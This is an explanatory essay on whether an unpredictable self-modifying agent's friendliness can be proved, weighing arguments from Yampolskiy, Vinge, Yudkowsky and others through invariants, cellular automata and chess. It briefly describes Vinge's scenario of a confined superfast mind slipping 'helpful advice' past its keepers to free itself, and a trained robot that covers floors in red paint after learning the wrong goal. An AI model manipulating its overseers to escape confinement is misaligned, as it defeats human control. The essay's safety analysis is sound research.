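# Unpredictable actions and provable goals in self-modifying agents

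## The claim and the terms it needs

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that acts toward some goal and can also rewrite its own code or build a replacement for itself. The rewritten or newly built agent is called its successor. If each successor is more capable than the agent before it, the people who wrote the first version may end up with a program far more capable than they are, and they would like some assurance that its goals will still be good for people. Having and keeping such goals is usually called friendliness, a placeholder term until someone defines it formally. The term comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published by the Singularity Institute, which was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

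According to one argument, we cannot prove that an agent is friendly, in the way that mathematicians prove theorems, because we cannot predict what a smarter agent will do. Without that prediction, the argument goes, we cannot prove that it will do only good things. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though he grants that people can make some predictions about the AIs they design, and so can aim for safer ones. He defines unpredictability as an inability to foresee a system's specific actions even when its final goals are known. This definition makes it easy to isolate the disputed inference, which is that we cannot prove an agent's goal because we cannot predict its actions.

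### The form of the inference

We treat the agent as a function A that takes a situation x and returns an action A(x). Predicting a particular action means finding A(x) for one x. Proving a general property P means showing that P(A(x)) holds for every x.

A person who has proved the general statement knows that A(x) has property P in the situation at hand. If many actions have that property, the proof narrows the possibilities but doesn't show which action the agent will take. So a person can have the proof without being able to predict the action, and the inference is invalid.

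Being unable to predict an action does rule out proving that it has property P if P is so narrow that anyone who knows P can immediately tell what the action is. For example, no one can prove "The agent returns 14 in this situation" without being able to predict the action. "The agent makes the best move" doesn't reveal the action in this way, even in a chess position with a single best move, because finding that move may be as hard as playing chess very well.

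An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. Friendliness may turn out to be unprovable for a reason other than our inability to predict the agent's next action, such as a theorem about what programs can prove about programs.

### An even number nobody can compute

Suppose a program returns `2*f(x)`, where f(x) is the number of ways a game of chess could continue from position x and end in a win for White. Computing f(x) in advance would take too long, so nobody knows what the program will return. But the output must be even, because f(x) is a whole number and twice any whole number is even. This proof uses no other fact about f, so it would be no harder if f took a billion times longer to compute.

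The proof also depends on the last instruction staying "multiply by 2". Suppose f can write to the program's own memory and, while running, replaces that instruction with "multiply by 3". Some outputs may then be odd, and the proof about the original code no longer applies. A self-modifying agent is designed to rewrite its own code, so a proof about it has to cover the rewriting too.

The second gap in the argument about even numbers is that it doesn't show that f halts. If f never halts on x, "every output is even" is true only because there is no output that could be odd. *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) distinguishes partial from total correctness. A program is partially correct if it gives correct results whenever it terminates, which is all the argument establishes, and totally correct if it also terminates.

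*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) generalizes this distinction. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property is a claim that some bad thing never happens. If a run violates it, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. A liveness property is a claim that some good thing eventually happens, and any finite beginning of a run can be continued so that it does. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

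The two need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at every step of the run. If the condition holds at the start and each instruction preserves it, then it holds throughout, however long the run. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) presents an early version of this method, in which each connection in a program's flow of control has a proposition that must hold whenever the run takes that connection. For example, if a program sets a total to 0 and adds 2 each time a long search finds a hit, then "the total is even" is an invariant, because zero is even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. The proof doesn't require knowing how many hits there will be.

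Proving liveness requires what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument. This typically involves finding a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever, like a countdown in whole numbers. The invariant does not provide such an argument, because the total remains an even number even in a search that never ends.

When Yudkowsky first described Friendliness, in 2001, he wrote of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions". Not harming people looks like a safety property, and benefiting them looks like a liveness property. A program that sits idle forever takes no harmful action, so an agent could satisfy a proof of the safety part alone and still be useless.

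### Proof systems, soundness and long chains of successors

Proofs about programs use a proof system, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* gives examples of such axioms and rules for ordinary programs. In a 1964 postscript quoted in Svozil's *Physical Unknowables*, Kurt Gödel defined a formal system as any mechanical procedure for producing formulas, called provable formulas. A computer can carry out a mechanical procedure, so an agent can look for proofs about programs, including its own, much as its designers can.

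The specification is the formal statement that a proof about a program establishes, such as "every output is even" above. The proof's value depends on T being sound, meaning that everything T proves is true. If "0 = 1" is added to the axioms of arithmetic, for example, the resulting system is unsound and proves both that every program is friendly and that every program is unfriendly.

If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, an agent that reasons only in T cannot prove that T is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove even that T is consistent, which is a weaker claim. Löb's theorem sets a stricter limit, since T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if T already proves S. This becomes a practical problem when the agent must decide whether to rely on a successor that also reasons in T.

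One reason to insist on proof rather than testing is that an agent may modify itself many times. Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, asks for techniques strong enough to carry a guarantee through a billion self-modifications in a row. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the goal, the probability that the goal survived a billion rewrites would be about e^−1000, which is effectively zero. Raising that probability to 99 percent would require reducing the chance of failure at each rewrite to about one in a hundred billion, which no realistic amount of testing could confirm.

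An invariant avoids the multiplication. It is enough to prove that the first agent has the property and that any agent with the property builds only successors that have it. The result then does not depend on the number of rewrites, just as it did not depend on the number of hits in the search.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

People who call an agent unpredictable may have any of several things in mind, and they bear on proof in different ways.

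The plainest is the amount of computation required. The chess count above has a definite value, but computing it would take more resources than anyone has. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, according to which the complex behaviour of some programs cannot be predicted without running them. But he also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change by a fixed rule, and found that some irreducible processes are predictable at a coarser level of description. They built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the small-scale detail.

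An action can also be unpredictable because predicting it is beyond the predictor's ability, which is what people usually mean when the agent is smarter than they are. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the standard reason, which is that anyone who could predict every move of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue. This kind of unpredictability depends on the predictor, so a rival machine may be able to predict an agent's actions even if the agent's programmers can't. It can also disappear in a simple, closed domain such as noughts and crosses, where even a superhuman player wouldn't surprise people because they already know the best play.

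The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Svozil derives from this that no general method can forecast every deterministic system capable of universal computation. He adds that each step of such a system may be computable, and that the undecidable questions concern behaviour over unbounded time. So if an agent has to act within the next minute, its next action can in principle be computed by running a copy in the same situation. Whether the agent will ever take a given action may well be undecidable, but that is a question about a general property of its behaviour. Undecidability therefore gives little support to the premise that particular actions are unpredictable, and if it threatens proofs of friendliness, it does so directly rather than through that premise.

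Giving a system a prediction of its own behavior can also make the prediction false. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction that it will flash green, and green when given the prediction that it will flash red. The box is deterministic and a beginner could program it, yet nobody can give it a correct prediction, however much they know about its workings. A prediction withheld from the box can be correct. Ismael traces the puzzle to Karl Popper and to a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven. The box is a clean example for the question of proof because one general property of it is obvious, namely that the light always differs from the prediction fed in. The same difficulty with prediction could arise for an agent that tries to predict its own choice, since the prediction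 is then available to the process that makes the choice.

Last, some events may be physically random. Svozil reports that most physicists think nothing determines the outcome of a single quantum event, though a minority hopes for a more complete theory. Chaotic systems follow deterministic laws but are also hard to predict, because no measurement of the starting state is exact and tiny errors grow until forecasts fail. A proof can still hold when an input is random. If `f(x)` is a whole number drawn from a quantum device, `2*f(x)` is still even.

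### What "provable" can mean

"Provable" is also ambiguous. In its strongest sense, it means decidable for all programs, so that a single algorithm can correctly determine whether any given program has the property. Rice's theorem rules this out for every non-trivial behavioural property.

A much weaker sense is that a proof exists for one program. A thread on the forum LessWrong, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, is an example of how easily people confuse the two. The original poster infers from the theorem that one agent cannot reliably learn another's decision theory from its source code. The first reply gives the example of a program consisting only of "return 0", which provably halts although the halting problem has no general solution. Another reply adds that Coq, a language for writing machine-checked proofs, accepts only programs that halt. Like a Coq user, a designer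 who chooses which program to build can reject any program she fails to prove safe, though she will also reject some that are safe.

Sometimes the agent itself produces the proof. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a mailing-list message, defines friendliness technically as an invariant that a recursively self-improving optimizer provably obeys, and wants the optimizer to produce the proof. He allows the proof to be conditional. For example, it might show that the optimizer is stable if Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, is consistent. An outside observer can assume in a proof that the agent's proof system is sound, but an agent confined to that system cannot, so the observer may be able to prove facts about the agent that the agent cannot prove itself.

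Finally, a guarantee may hold only with some probability. A proof about code concerns an abstract object, but the transistors that run the code can fail. Yudkowsky accepts this in the same message. He wants the model to include the chance of hardware error and the design to survive any single flipped bit, and he compares the task to Eric Drexler's design for a mechanical logic unit with a failure probability of 10^−64. For a different step, checking that the invariant matches what the programmers intended, he would settle for about 90 percent. The gap between those two figures reflects how unevenly proof covers the problem. Yampolskiy's "100%" also loses some force, since Yudkowsky was not offering certainty about a physical machine.

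### Friendliness of what?

The placeholder is still ambiguous. Friendliness could be a property of the agent's outputs, of its decision criterion (the rule by which it ranks and chooses options), or of the results in the world. An example from Yudkowsky in 2001 helps distinguish them. On an imaginary planet, two factions quarrel over whether cars should drive on the left or the right. A perfectly friendly traffic controller sends cars to whichever side in fact causes fewer accidents. The output is "left" or "right", the decision criterion is "fewest accidents", and the result is the number of people who get hurt.

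If the controller has bad statistics, its criterion is as good as before, but its output is wrong and more people are hurt. The result can also be terrible when the criterion and output are both fine, for example if the statistics are good but a bridge collapses that no one could have foreseen. A list of approved outputs would not help the designers much, because the right output depends on facts they may not have. One of Yudkowsky's design requirements was that a friendly AI need not be told what to do in every possible situation.

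His own usage shifted among the three. In 2001 he used "Friendly" to describe external behaviours, without implying any particular internal design. In the 2005 message he asked for a model that puts nearly all its probability on friendly outcomes, which are results. By 2008 the guarantee covered the AI's "internal search criterion for actions, rather than external consequences".

The choice changes what must be proved. If friendliness belongs to outputs, the specification has the form already given, that P(A(x)) holds for every x. If it belongs to the decision criterion, the specification describes how A computes its answer, which may differ between two agents that return the same actions. If it belongs to results, the specification also needs a function W(x, a), which gives what happens when the agent takes action a in situation x. The statement to prove is then that P(W(x, A(x))) holds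 for every x. The agent's code determines A but not W, so a proof about results needs premises about the world as well as about the program.

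## The case that unpredictable actions rule out a guarantee

### Vinge's opaque wall

The best-known claim that people cannot foresee a world run by smarter minds comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem early because they try to work out in detail what technology will do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future", and they could not work out what lay beyond it, even with their most careful extrapolations.

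Vinge argued mostly by analogy. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He called a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weakly" superhuman, and people could presumably follow its reasoning if they had enough time. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours more in the way ours differs from a dog's, so extra time wouldn't help us follow it.

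He also explained why this matters for safety. Suppose a mind thinks a million times faster than its keepers, who confine it to a house with a narrow data link. Over years of its own time, it could devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. The keepers could read the advice without recognizing its purpose.

It isn't clear how much of the future Vinge considered unknowable. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the point with him on the Extropians mailing list, where he limited his claim to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In the same message he ranked several scenarios by likelihood, though he called betting on them foolish. Hal Finney had already objected to comparing our understanding of posthumans to an insect's understanding of us. A butterfly knows almost nothing about people, but it avoids them as it avoids other large animals,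 which helps it survive because some people do try to catch butterflies. Finney concluded that we might predict simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without understanding the rest. But the butterfly's crude model of people gives it no warning of insecticide, so it matters a great deal which aspects we can predict.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn the idea into a theorem. He claims that no person can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. His proof is by contradiction:

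1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

He adds that we already see this in narrow systems. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero did not know what their systems would decide on each turn. They could predict only that the systems would try to win.

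The weak step is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as an agent must be as smart as it is. A person with a second copy of Deep Blue could give it the same positions and win games by playing the moves it chose, but that wouldn't make her a great chess player. The proof therefore has to exclude predictions that a person gets from a machine. It also has to specify whether being smart includes being fast. If someone described a situation to us years ahead, we might reach the same decision as one of Vinge's weakly superhuman minds, only a million times more slowly.

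Some predictions don't require the agent's skill. Anyone who reads in a chess program's code that it always opens with the king's pawn can predict its first move without knowing why the move is good. This method won't work for every move of a strong program, so it doesn't refute the proof. But it shows that the proof's first line must be about predicting *every* decision, since someone can predict a few without being as smart as the machine.

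With that reading and those restrictions, the proof by contradiction is valid, but it shows only that there is at least one decision an unaided person cannot predict. It doesn't show how many such decisions there are or which ones they are, and they could all be choices between harmless options.

Unpredictable actions would rule out a guarantee only if "not every action is predictable" implied "no important property of all the actions is provable". The doubled chess count is a counterexample, since it is unpredictable but provably even. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, counters a similar inference about programs in general with an easily predicted program, which prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes.

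The proof would also apply to any two minds of unequal ability. A patient who could predict every decision her surgeon will make during an operation would have to know as much about surgery as he does. She can't predict them, but she may have good reason to believe that he is trying to save her life. If she doubts his motives, it is not because she is ignorant of surgery.

### What the concession about outcomes costs

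Yampolskiy grants that we can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing its intermediate steps, much as we predict physical processes without following each atom. He also quotes people who disagreed with Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought we might predict much of the later world from the values of the first superintelligence's creators. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude.

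If we can predict overall behaviour without knowing the individual actions, then not knowing the actions doesn't by itself keep us from knowing whether the outcome will be good. So, given this concession, Yampolskiy's proof doesn't directly support his conclusion that AI can never be 100 percent safe. He can still point to the word "typically", which falls short of a guarantee. But that doubt comes from our imperfect forecasts of outcomes, not from his proof, which is about decisions.

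His later work moves in this direction. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) catalogue dozens of impossibility claims and grade how well each is proven. They mark unpredictability as proven, but not rigorously, and add the question "definition of superhuman?". They also note that the proof leaves room for imperfect predictions that are precise enough, and ask how much predictability would suffice.

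They still hold that nobody can ever obtain a 100 percent guarantee of safety, because deductive systems have limits and because we don't know the axioms of the physical world we live in. They write that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. The point about unknown axioms concerns outcomes in the world and applies as much to bridges as to AI. The point about deduction depends on results such as Rice's theorem, which would hold even if every agent were easy to predict.

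*There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, the publisher's announcement of Yampolskiy's book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, emphasizes the burden of proof. It says he warns that people should not develop AI without proof that they can control it. This is much easier to defend than the impossibility claim, because it requires only that nobody has produced such a proof.

### The argument from paths

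Another of Yampolskiy's arguments assumes that we know the agent's goal. He writes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are undesirable and unsafe, mostly because of side effects. Someone might learn to predict the overall outcome with some statistical certainty but still be unable to predict all the steps a superior intelligence would take to reach it, and those steps may be harmful.

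This argument is better than the proof by contradiction because it doesn't depend on a definition of "smart" and its central point is correct. Proving that a run ends in a good state establishes nothing about the states on the way. A delivery robot that provably reaches the customer's door might cross a flower bed or a motorway to get there.

However, we can't infer how likely an agent is to take a bad path from how many there are, because the agent doesn't pick its path at random. A designer can also prove something about every step, not just the last one. Suppose the designer gives the robot a map that shows only pavements and pedestrian crossings, and the robot uses it to plan its route. If the map is accurate and the robot follows its plan, every step will be on a pavement or a crossing. This proof holds even though the designer doesn't know which route the robot will take, since that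 depends on the day's roadworks, and even if forbidden routes outnumber permitted ones by billions to one.

The argument regains some force when we can't say in advance which steps are harmful. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital on agents with "strong cognitive uncontainability", which know facts we don't and can use them in strategies we wouldn't recognize in advance as successful. One reason to expect such agents is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the strategies of people in the twentieth, even though the two groups were biologically the same.

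A general proof can cover actions nobody has thought of, just as a proof that every output is even covers numbers nobody has written down. But the designer must describe harm in terms that classify those actions correctly. A rule about pavements will be of little use against a robot that discovers a new way to travel, and the fault in that case lies in the specification.

Vinge raised a different worry, that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the more dangerous kind. A robot that keeps to pavements is indeed slower than one that cuts through gardens. Vinge's argument is a reason to fear that people won't build the safe machine, but it assumes that they could.

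### Prediction before alignment

In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is a more basic problem than value alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose values match ours. They define a target set of acceptable outcomes, such as all those in which humanity survives or all those in which the AI doesn't lie to its operators. The prediction problem is to find methods for predicting whether the outcomes of running an AI will fall in that set. They consider it more basic because knowing that a system is aligned entails knowing what kinds of states it will work towards.

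The essay uses "prediction" more broadly than Yampolskiy does. One can know that every outcome will fall in the target set without foreseeing any particular action. The essay explicitly says that safety doesn't require predicting every output, which would defeat the system's purpose. So the priority of prediction in this sense doesn't support the inference that unpredictable actions rule out a guarantee.

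Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the reply that knowing the agent's goals would be enough. They say that an agent's utility function, the numerical score by which it ranks outcomes, might just summarise what the agent tends to do, as when "rabbits desire carrots" means only that rabbits tend to eat them. In that case we can't know the function until we know the behaviour, so the reply is circular.

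Alternatively, the system might acquire its utility function in training, and we may misread what it has learned. In the paper's example, a robot has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its designers assume that it values solving labyrinths, but after release it gets hold of red paint and starts covering the ground, because it had learned to value red floors.

Engineers could still write the utility function into the system directly. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing such a function would solve the prediction problem, but they object that hard-wired utility functions are a technological fantasy for the kinds of systems likely to reach general intelligence. By granting this, they give up the claim that unpredictable actions make a guarantee impossible in principle. They still disagree with the other side about whether anyone can build an agent with a known decision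 criterion or find out the criterion of an existing agent.

They also suspect a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability, reasoning that a system is arguably not so intelligent if a duller one can easily predict what it will do. This is plausible for particular actions, where it is a looser version of Yampolskiy's proof. But they need it to be true of target sets, where greater ability can make prediction easier. An amateur chess player will find a grandmaster's next move harder to predict than a beginner's, but the result of the grandmaster's game easier to predict. Arbital's term for this combination is Vingean uncertainty.

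### The self-prediction argument

The essay's main argument against proofs of safety concerns agents that predict themselves. Its first premise is that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because the only way to reach the result is to weigh the reasons. Its second premise is that if a safety-prediction algorithm existed for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent could run it on itself. The algorithm would have to be simpler than the agent, and such an agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself. The agent would then know for certain how its deliberations about harmful behaviour would turn out. The first premise rules this out, so no such algorithm can exist.

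The two premises conflict only if knowing that a result will fall in the target set counts as predicting the result, and often it doesn't. In one of the essay's examples, a person is deciding between pasta and ratatouille for dinner. She may be certain that she won't serve poison, but she still has to choose between the two dishes.

The conflict is real if the agent seriously deliberates about whether to leave the target set, but an agent whose decision criterion excludes those options does not deliberate about them. A defender might answer that a truly intelligent agent can reconsider anything, including what its criterion excludes. That claim would need its own argument, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they have no argument from first principles even for their first premise, which they offer as intuitively plausible.

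They accept that the self-prediction argument doesn't affect probabilistic predictions, because people make these about themselves all the time. A person can be fairly sure, without thinking about it in detail, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. So the argument applies only to "provably safe" AI. They respond to the probabilistic alternative by asking for provable error margins and by appealing to the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. On their reading, the theorem means that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI and might need checking just as much.

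Brcic and Yampolskiy read the theorem more narrowly. It applies to the simplest of the *optimal* regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without a model of the room's air currents. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a checker much simpler than the AI, though it doesn't show how to build one.

### Irreducible in detail, predictable in outline

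Cellular automata allow an exact study of the difference between details and outlines. The simplest consist of a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram hypothesized that most of the rules with complex behaviour are computationally irreducible, meaning that finding the row's state after a million steps takes a million steps of computing.

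Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, build their simpler automata by grouping the cells into blocks of N and translating each block into a single coarse cell. Let f be the original rule, g the coarse rule and C the translation. The coarse description is valid if, for every starting row s,

C(f^N(s)) = g(C(s)),

where f^N means N steps of f. In words, running the detailed process for N steps and then blurring the result gives the same row as blurring first and running the coarse rule once. Since this is true of every starting row, we can apply it again to the next N steps, and so on without end. Anyone who needs only the outline can ignore the details. Israeli and Goldenfeld found valid coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 resist for a deep reason or for lack of computing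 power.

One example is rule 146, whose behaviour looks random. If each block of three cells is treated as one coarse cell, which is 1 only when all three cells are 1, the coarse cells follow the much simpler rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step, so runs of ones shrink steadily from the edges.

Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 only if it and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111. Checking the combinations by hand shows that three adjacent cells can all become 1 only where there were five ones in a row. So every run of three or more ones loses a cell at each end at every step, and no new run of three forms. If the longest run in the starting row has 99 ones, there will never be three ones in a row from the 49th step on. We can prove this without predicting anything else about the row.

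Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, though. Rule 110 is irreducible, because it can carry out any computation that a computer can, but the simple outline that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is trivial. The outline shows only that the sequence 01010 may occur in the starting row but never afterwards.

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld study an automaton by Albert and Culik that has fourteen possible states per cell and can emulate every other cellular automaton. Its design leaves part of the rule table blank, and they filled the blanks with an instruction to copy the cell's current value. The completed automaton has an outline in which every coarse cell keeps its value. This outline tracks three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the more complicated activity.

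Israeli and Goldenfeld point out, however, that the system determines which outlines, or coarse descriptions, are valid, and an observer can only choose among those. For an automaton that can carry out any computation, no general method decides whether a given starting row will ever reach a resting state, though this sounds like a question about the outline. Harm to people might turn out to be as easy to track as the persistent structures, or as hard to foresee as whether an automaton will come to rest. Automata follow fixed rules and have no surroundings, so these results are only an analogy for agents that rewrite themselves and act in the world.

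### The premise that would make the inference valid

We can prove some properties of a program's behaviour without running it. The argument about rule 146, for example, covers every possible starting row and doesn't require running the rule on any of them. Unpredictable actions would make friendliness unprovable if running a program were the only way to establish a property of its behaviour. Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, whom Yampolskiy quotes, come close to saying this when they write of limits on verifying code "unless we execute the code, and observe its behavior", but it is false as a claim about all programs.

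The argument would also work with a weaker premise. If everything we can establish in advance about a particular agent is compatible with its doing harm, we cannot prove that it is friendly. The red-floor robot is close to being such an agent, since the designers' evidence from the labyrinth fits both the goal they wanted and the goal it has.

Whether an agent is like this depends partly on its design. Israeli and Goldenfeld got their outline of Albert and Culik's automaton by choosing how to fill in the blank parts of its table. An agent's designer has a similar freedom to look for a program whose harmful actions she can rule out, even if she can't predict its other actions.

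## The case that a goal can be known when the actions cannot

Yudkowsky gave the usual reply to the argument from unpredictability in three blog posts from October 2008. He accepted that nobody can predict a much smarter agent's particular actions, but argued that someone who knows the agent's goal and how good it is at achieving such goals can often predict the result.

### The chess master and the drive to the airport

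In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky imagines playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Yudkowsky is a very weak player, but he can guess a few things about Kasparov's next move. Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and he won't make a move that allows an immediate checkmate. Yudkowsky is less sure that Kasparov won't leave his queen open to capture, because the sacrifice might have a purpose Yudkowsky can't see. He can predict that Kasparov will win, even though he can predict little else about the move.

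In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is the better player if the belief doesn't help predict his moves. Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. In any given position, Yudkowsky would guess the same next move for either man, the best one he can find himself. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he puts more probability on the game ending in a win for Kasparov than in a draw or a win for Mr. G, and the result can prove him wrong.

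His other example is a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend drives him to the airport. The visitor doesn't know which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took a different route. He only has to assume that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

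Yudkowsky contrasts this with more familiar kinds of forecast. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by calculating forward step by step from where they are now. Sometimes a shortcut lets us skip the steps. If a coin starts heads up and flips over every minute, we know it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each flip. But the same shortcut also gives the coin's face after 37 minutes, whereas the visitor can work out the destination but none of the turns on the way there.

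*Aiming at the Target* generalises the idea by representing an agent's preference ordering as a target. Each point is a possible outcome, with the most preferred at the centre and equally preferred ones on the same ring. The more intelligent Yudkowsky believes an agent to be, the more probability he puts near the centre. If a powerful enemy opposes the agent, he may expect a result far from the centre, but he still expects a more intelligent agent to lose less badly.

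This forecast requires knowing the goal as well as the ability. Someone who knows how strong Kasparov is, but not which colour he is playing, cannot predict whether White or Black will win.

### Why an expert's surprises differ from noise

To separate the two kinds of unpredictability, Yudkowsky imagines a chess machine based on his own guesses about Kasparov. In every position he assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make, and the machine picks a move at random with those probabilities. He is exactly as uncertain about the machine's next move as he is about Kasparov's, yet he would easily beat the machine and easily lose to Kasparov. He concludes that the unpredictability of intelligence is "not like the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator". Yampolskiy uses this sentence as an epigraph to the paper that contains his proof by contradiction.

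The drive to the airport shows that someone can be equally uncertain about the steps in two cases and still forecast different results. Suppose there are ten junctions, and at each one the visitor gives each of the three directions a probability of 1/3. He would give the same probabilities if the driver rolled a die at each junction, but then the chance of following any particular route would be 1 in 3^10, or 1 in 59,049. His friend instead chooses each turn based on the layout of the city. The visitor doesn't know the layout, so this doesn't help him predict any single turn, but it does let him forecast that they will reach the airport.

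Chess is a stranger case, because the board hides nothing and the rules determine which moves are good. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence of moves m₁, m₂, …, mₙ is

Pr(m₁) × Pr(m₂ given m₁) × … × Pr(mₙ given m₁, …, mₙ₋₁).

If Yudkowsky's own way of playing is fixed, his probabilities for his opponent's moves determine the probability of every complete game, and so the probability that he wins. A reasoner with unlimited computing power therefore could not assign the same move probabilities to Kasparov and the random machine in every position and still expect different results. Yudkowsky can because, as he points out, he isn't logically omniscient, meaning he can't work out everything that follows from his beliefs. Nobody could do the calculation needed to make his forecasts for individual moves consistent with his forecast for the game.

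He also claims that a strong opponent's surprising move should make him more confident that he will lose, whereas a surprising move from the random machine should make him more confident that he will win. Suppose an observer expects Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, to play the move y, but it plays x, which looks bad to her. Deep Blue picks the move it scores highest, so it must have scored x above y and every other legal move. A hidden flaw in y would explain only why x scored above y. Since x also scored above all the others, it is probably much better than it looks. A surprising move from the random machine gives no such evidence.

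This inference has exceptions. A strong player who is losing may try a strange move because all the normal moves lose, and then a surprising move is a sign that the player is in trouble.

Some readers doubted that being able to predict an outcome without predicting the actions is special to intelligence. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* noted that a player who picks moves at random is also unpredictable, yet we can confidently predict that he will lose. Another, on *Belief in Intelligence*, gave the example of a pinball, which takes an unpredictable path to the hole at the bottom of the machine. A reply in the same thread is that anyone who knows the odds of every bounce can show from them that the ball will reach the bottom. A human forecaster who had odds for each of Kasparov's moves would still need to know that Kasparov is trying to win in order to predict the result.

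The reply is right about how the cases differ, but the objectors are also right that unpredictable steps can lead to predictable results without any intelligence. This helps the case for proof, because if the combination depended on something unique to intelligent minds, a proof would first need a theory of intelligence.

### How uncertain the move and the result are

We can measure both uncertainties in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is

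H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If an opponent has 32 legal moves and all seem equally likely, a player trying to predict the next one is missing log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. That is the most he could be missing, and even a weak player could usually rule out a few moves.

For the result, we can use the Elo system, which rates chess players by their past games. A player who is rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

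E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If we ignore draws, this is the probability of winning, and the uncertainty about the result is about 0.44 bits.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Uncertainty about the result | Uncertainty about the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 5 bits |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits | 5 bits |
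| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits | 5 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 5 bits |

Part of the difference between the 5 bits and the 0.44 bits comes from asking a coarser question, because a question with two possible answers can never carry more than 1 bit. It is fairer to compare the 0.44 bits with the 1 bit for evenly matched players.

The answer to a coarse question can still be hard to predict. If 16 of the 32 moves end on a light square, then "Will the piece land on a light square?" also has only two answers, but the answer carries a full bit of information. The winner is easier to predict than the colour because the stronger player is trying to win and doesn't care about the colour.

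A chess player with a 400-point rating lead still loses one game in eleven. Those odds are good enough for a bet, but they are far from a guarantee.

### Vingean uncertainty and Vinge's Principle

Vingean uncertainty is the combination of unpredictable actions and a predictable result. It is named after Vernor Vinge, but it contradicts the stronger readings of his "opaque wall", because it allows us to know something important about minds smarter than ours.

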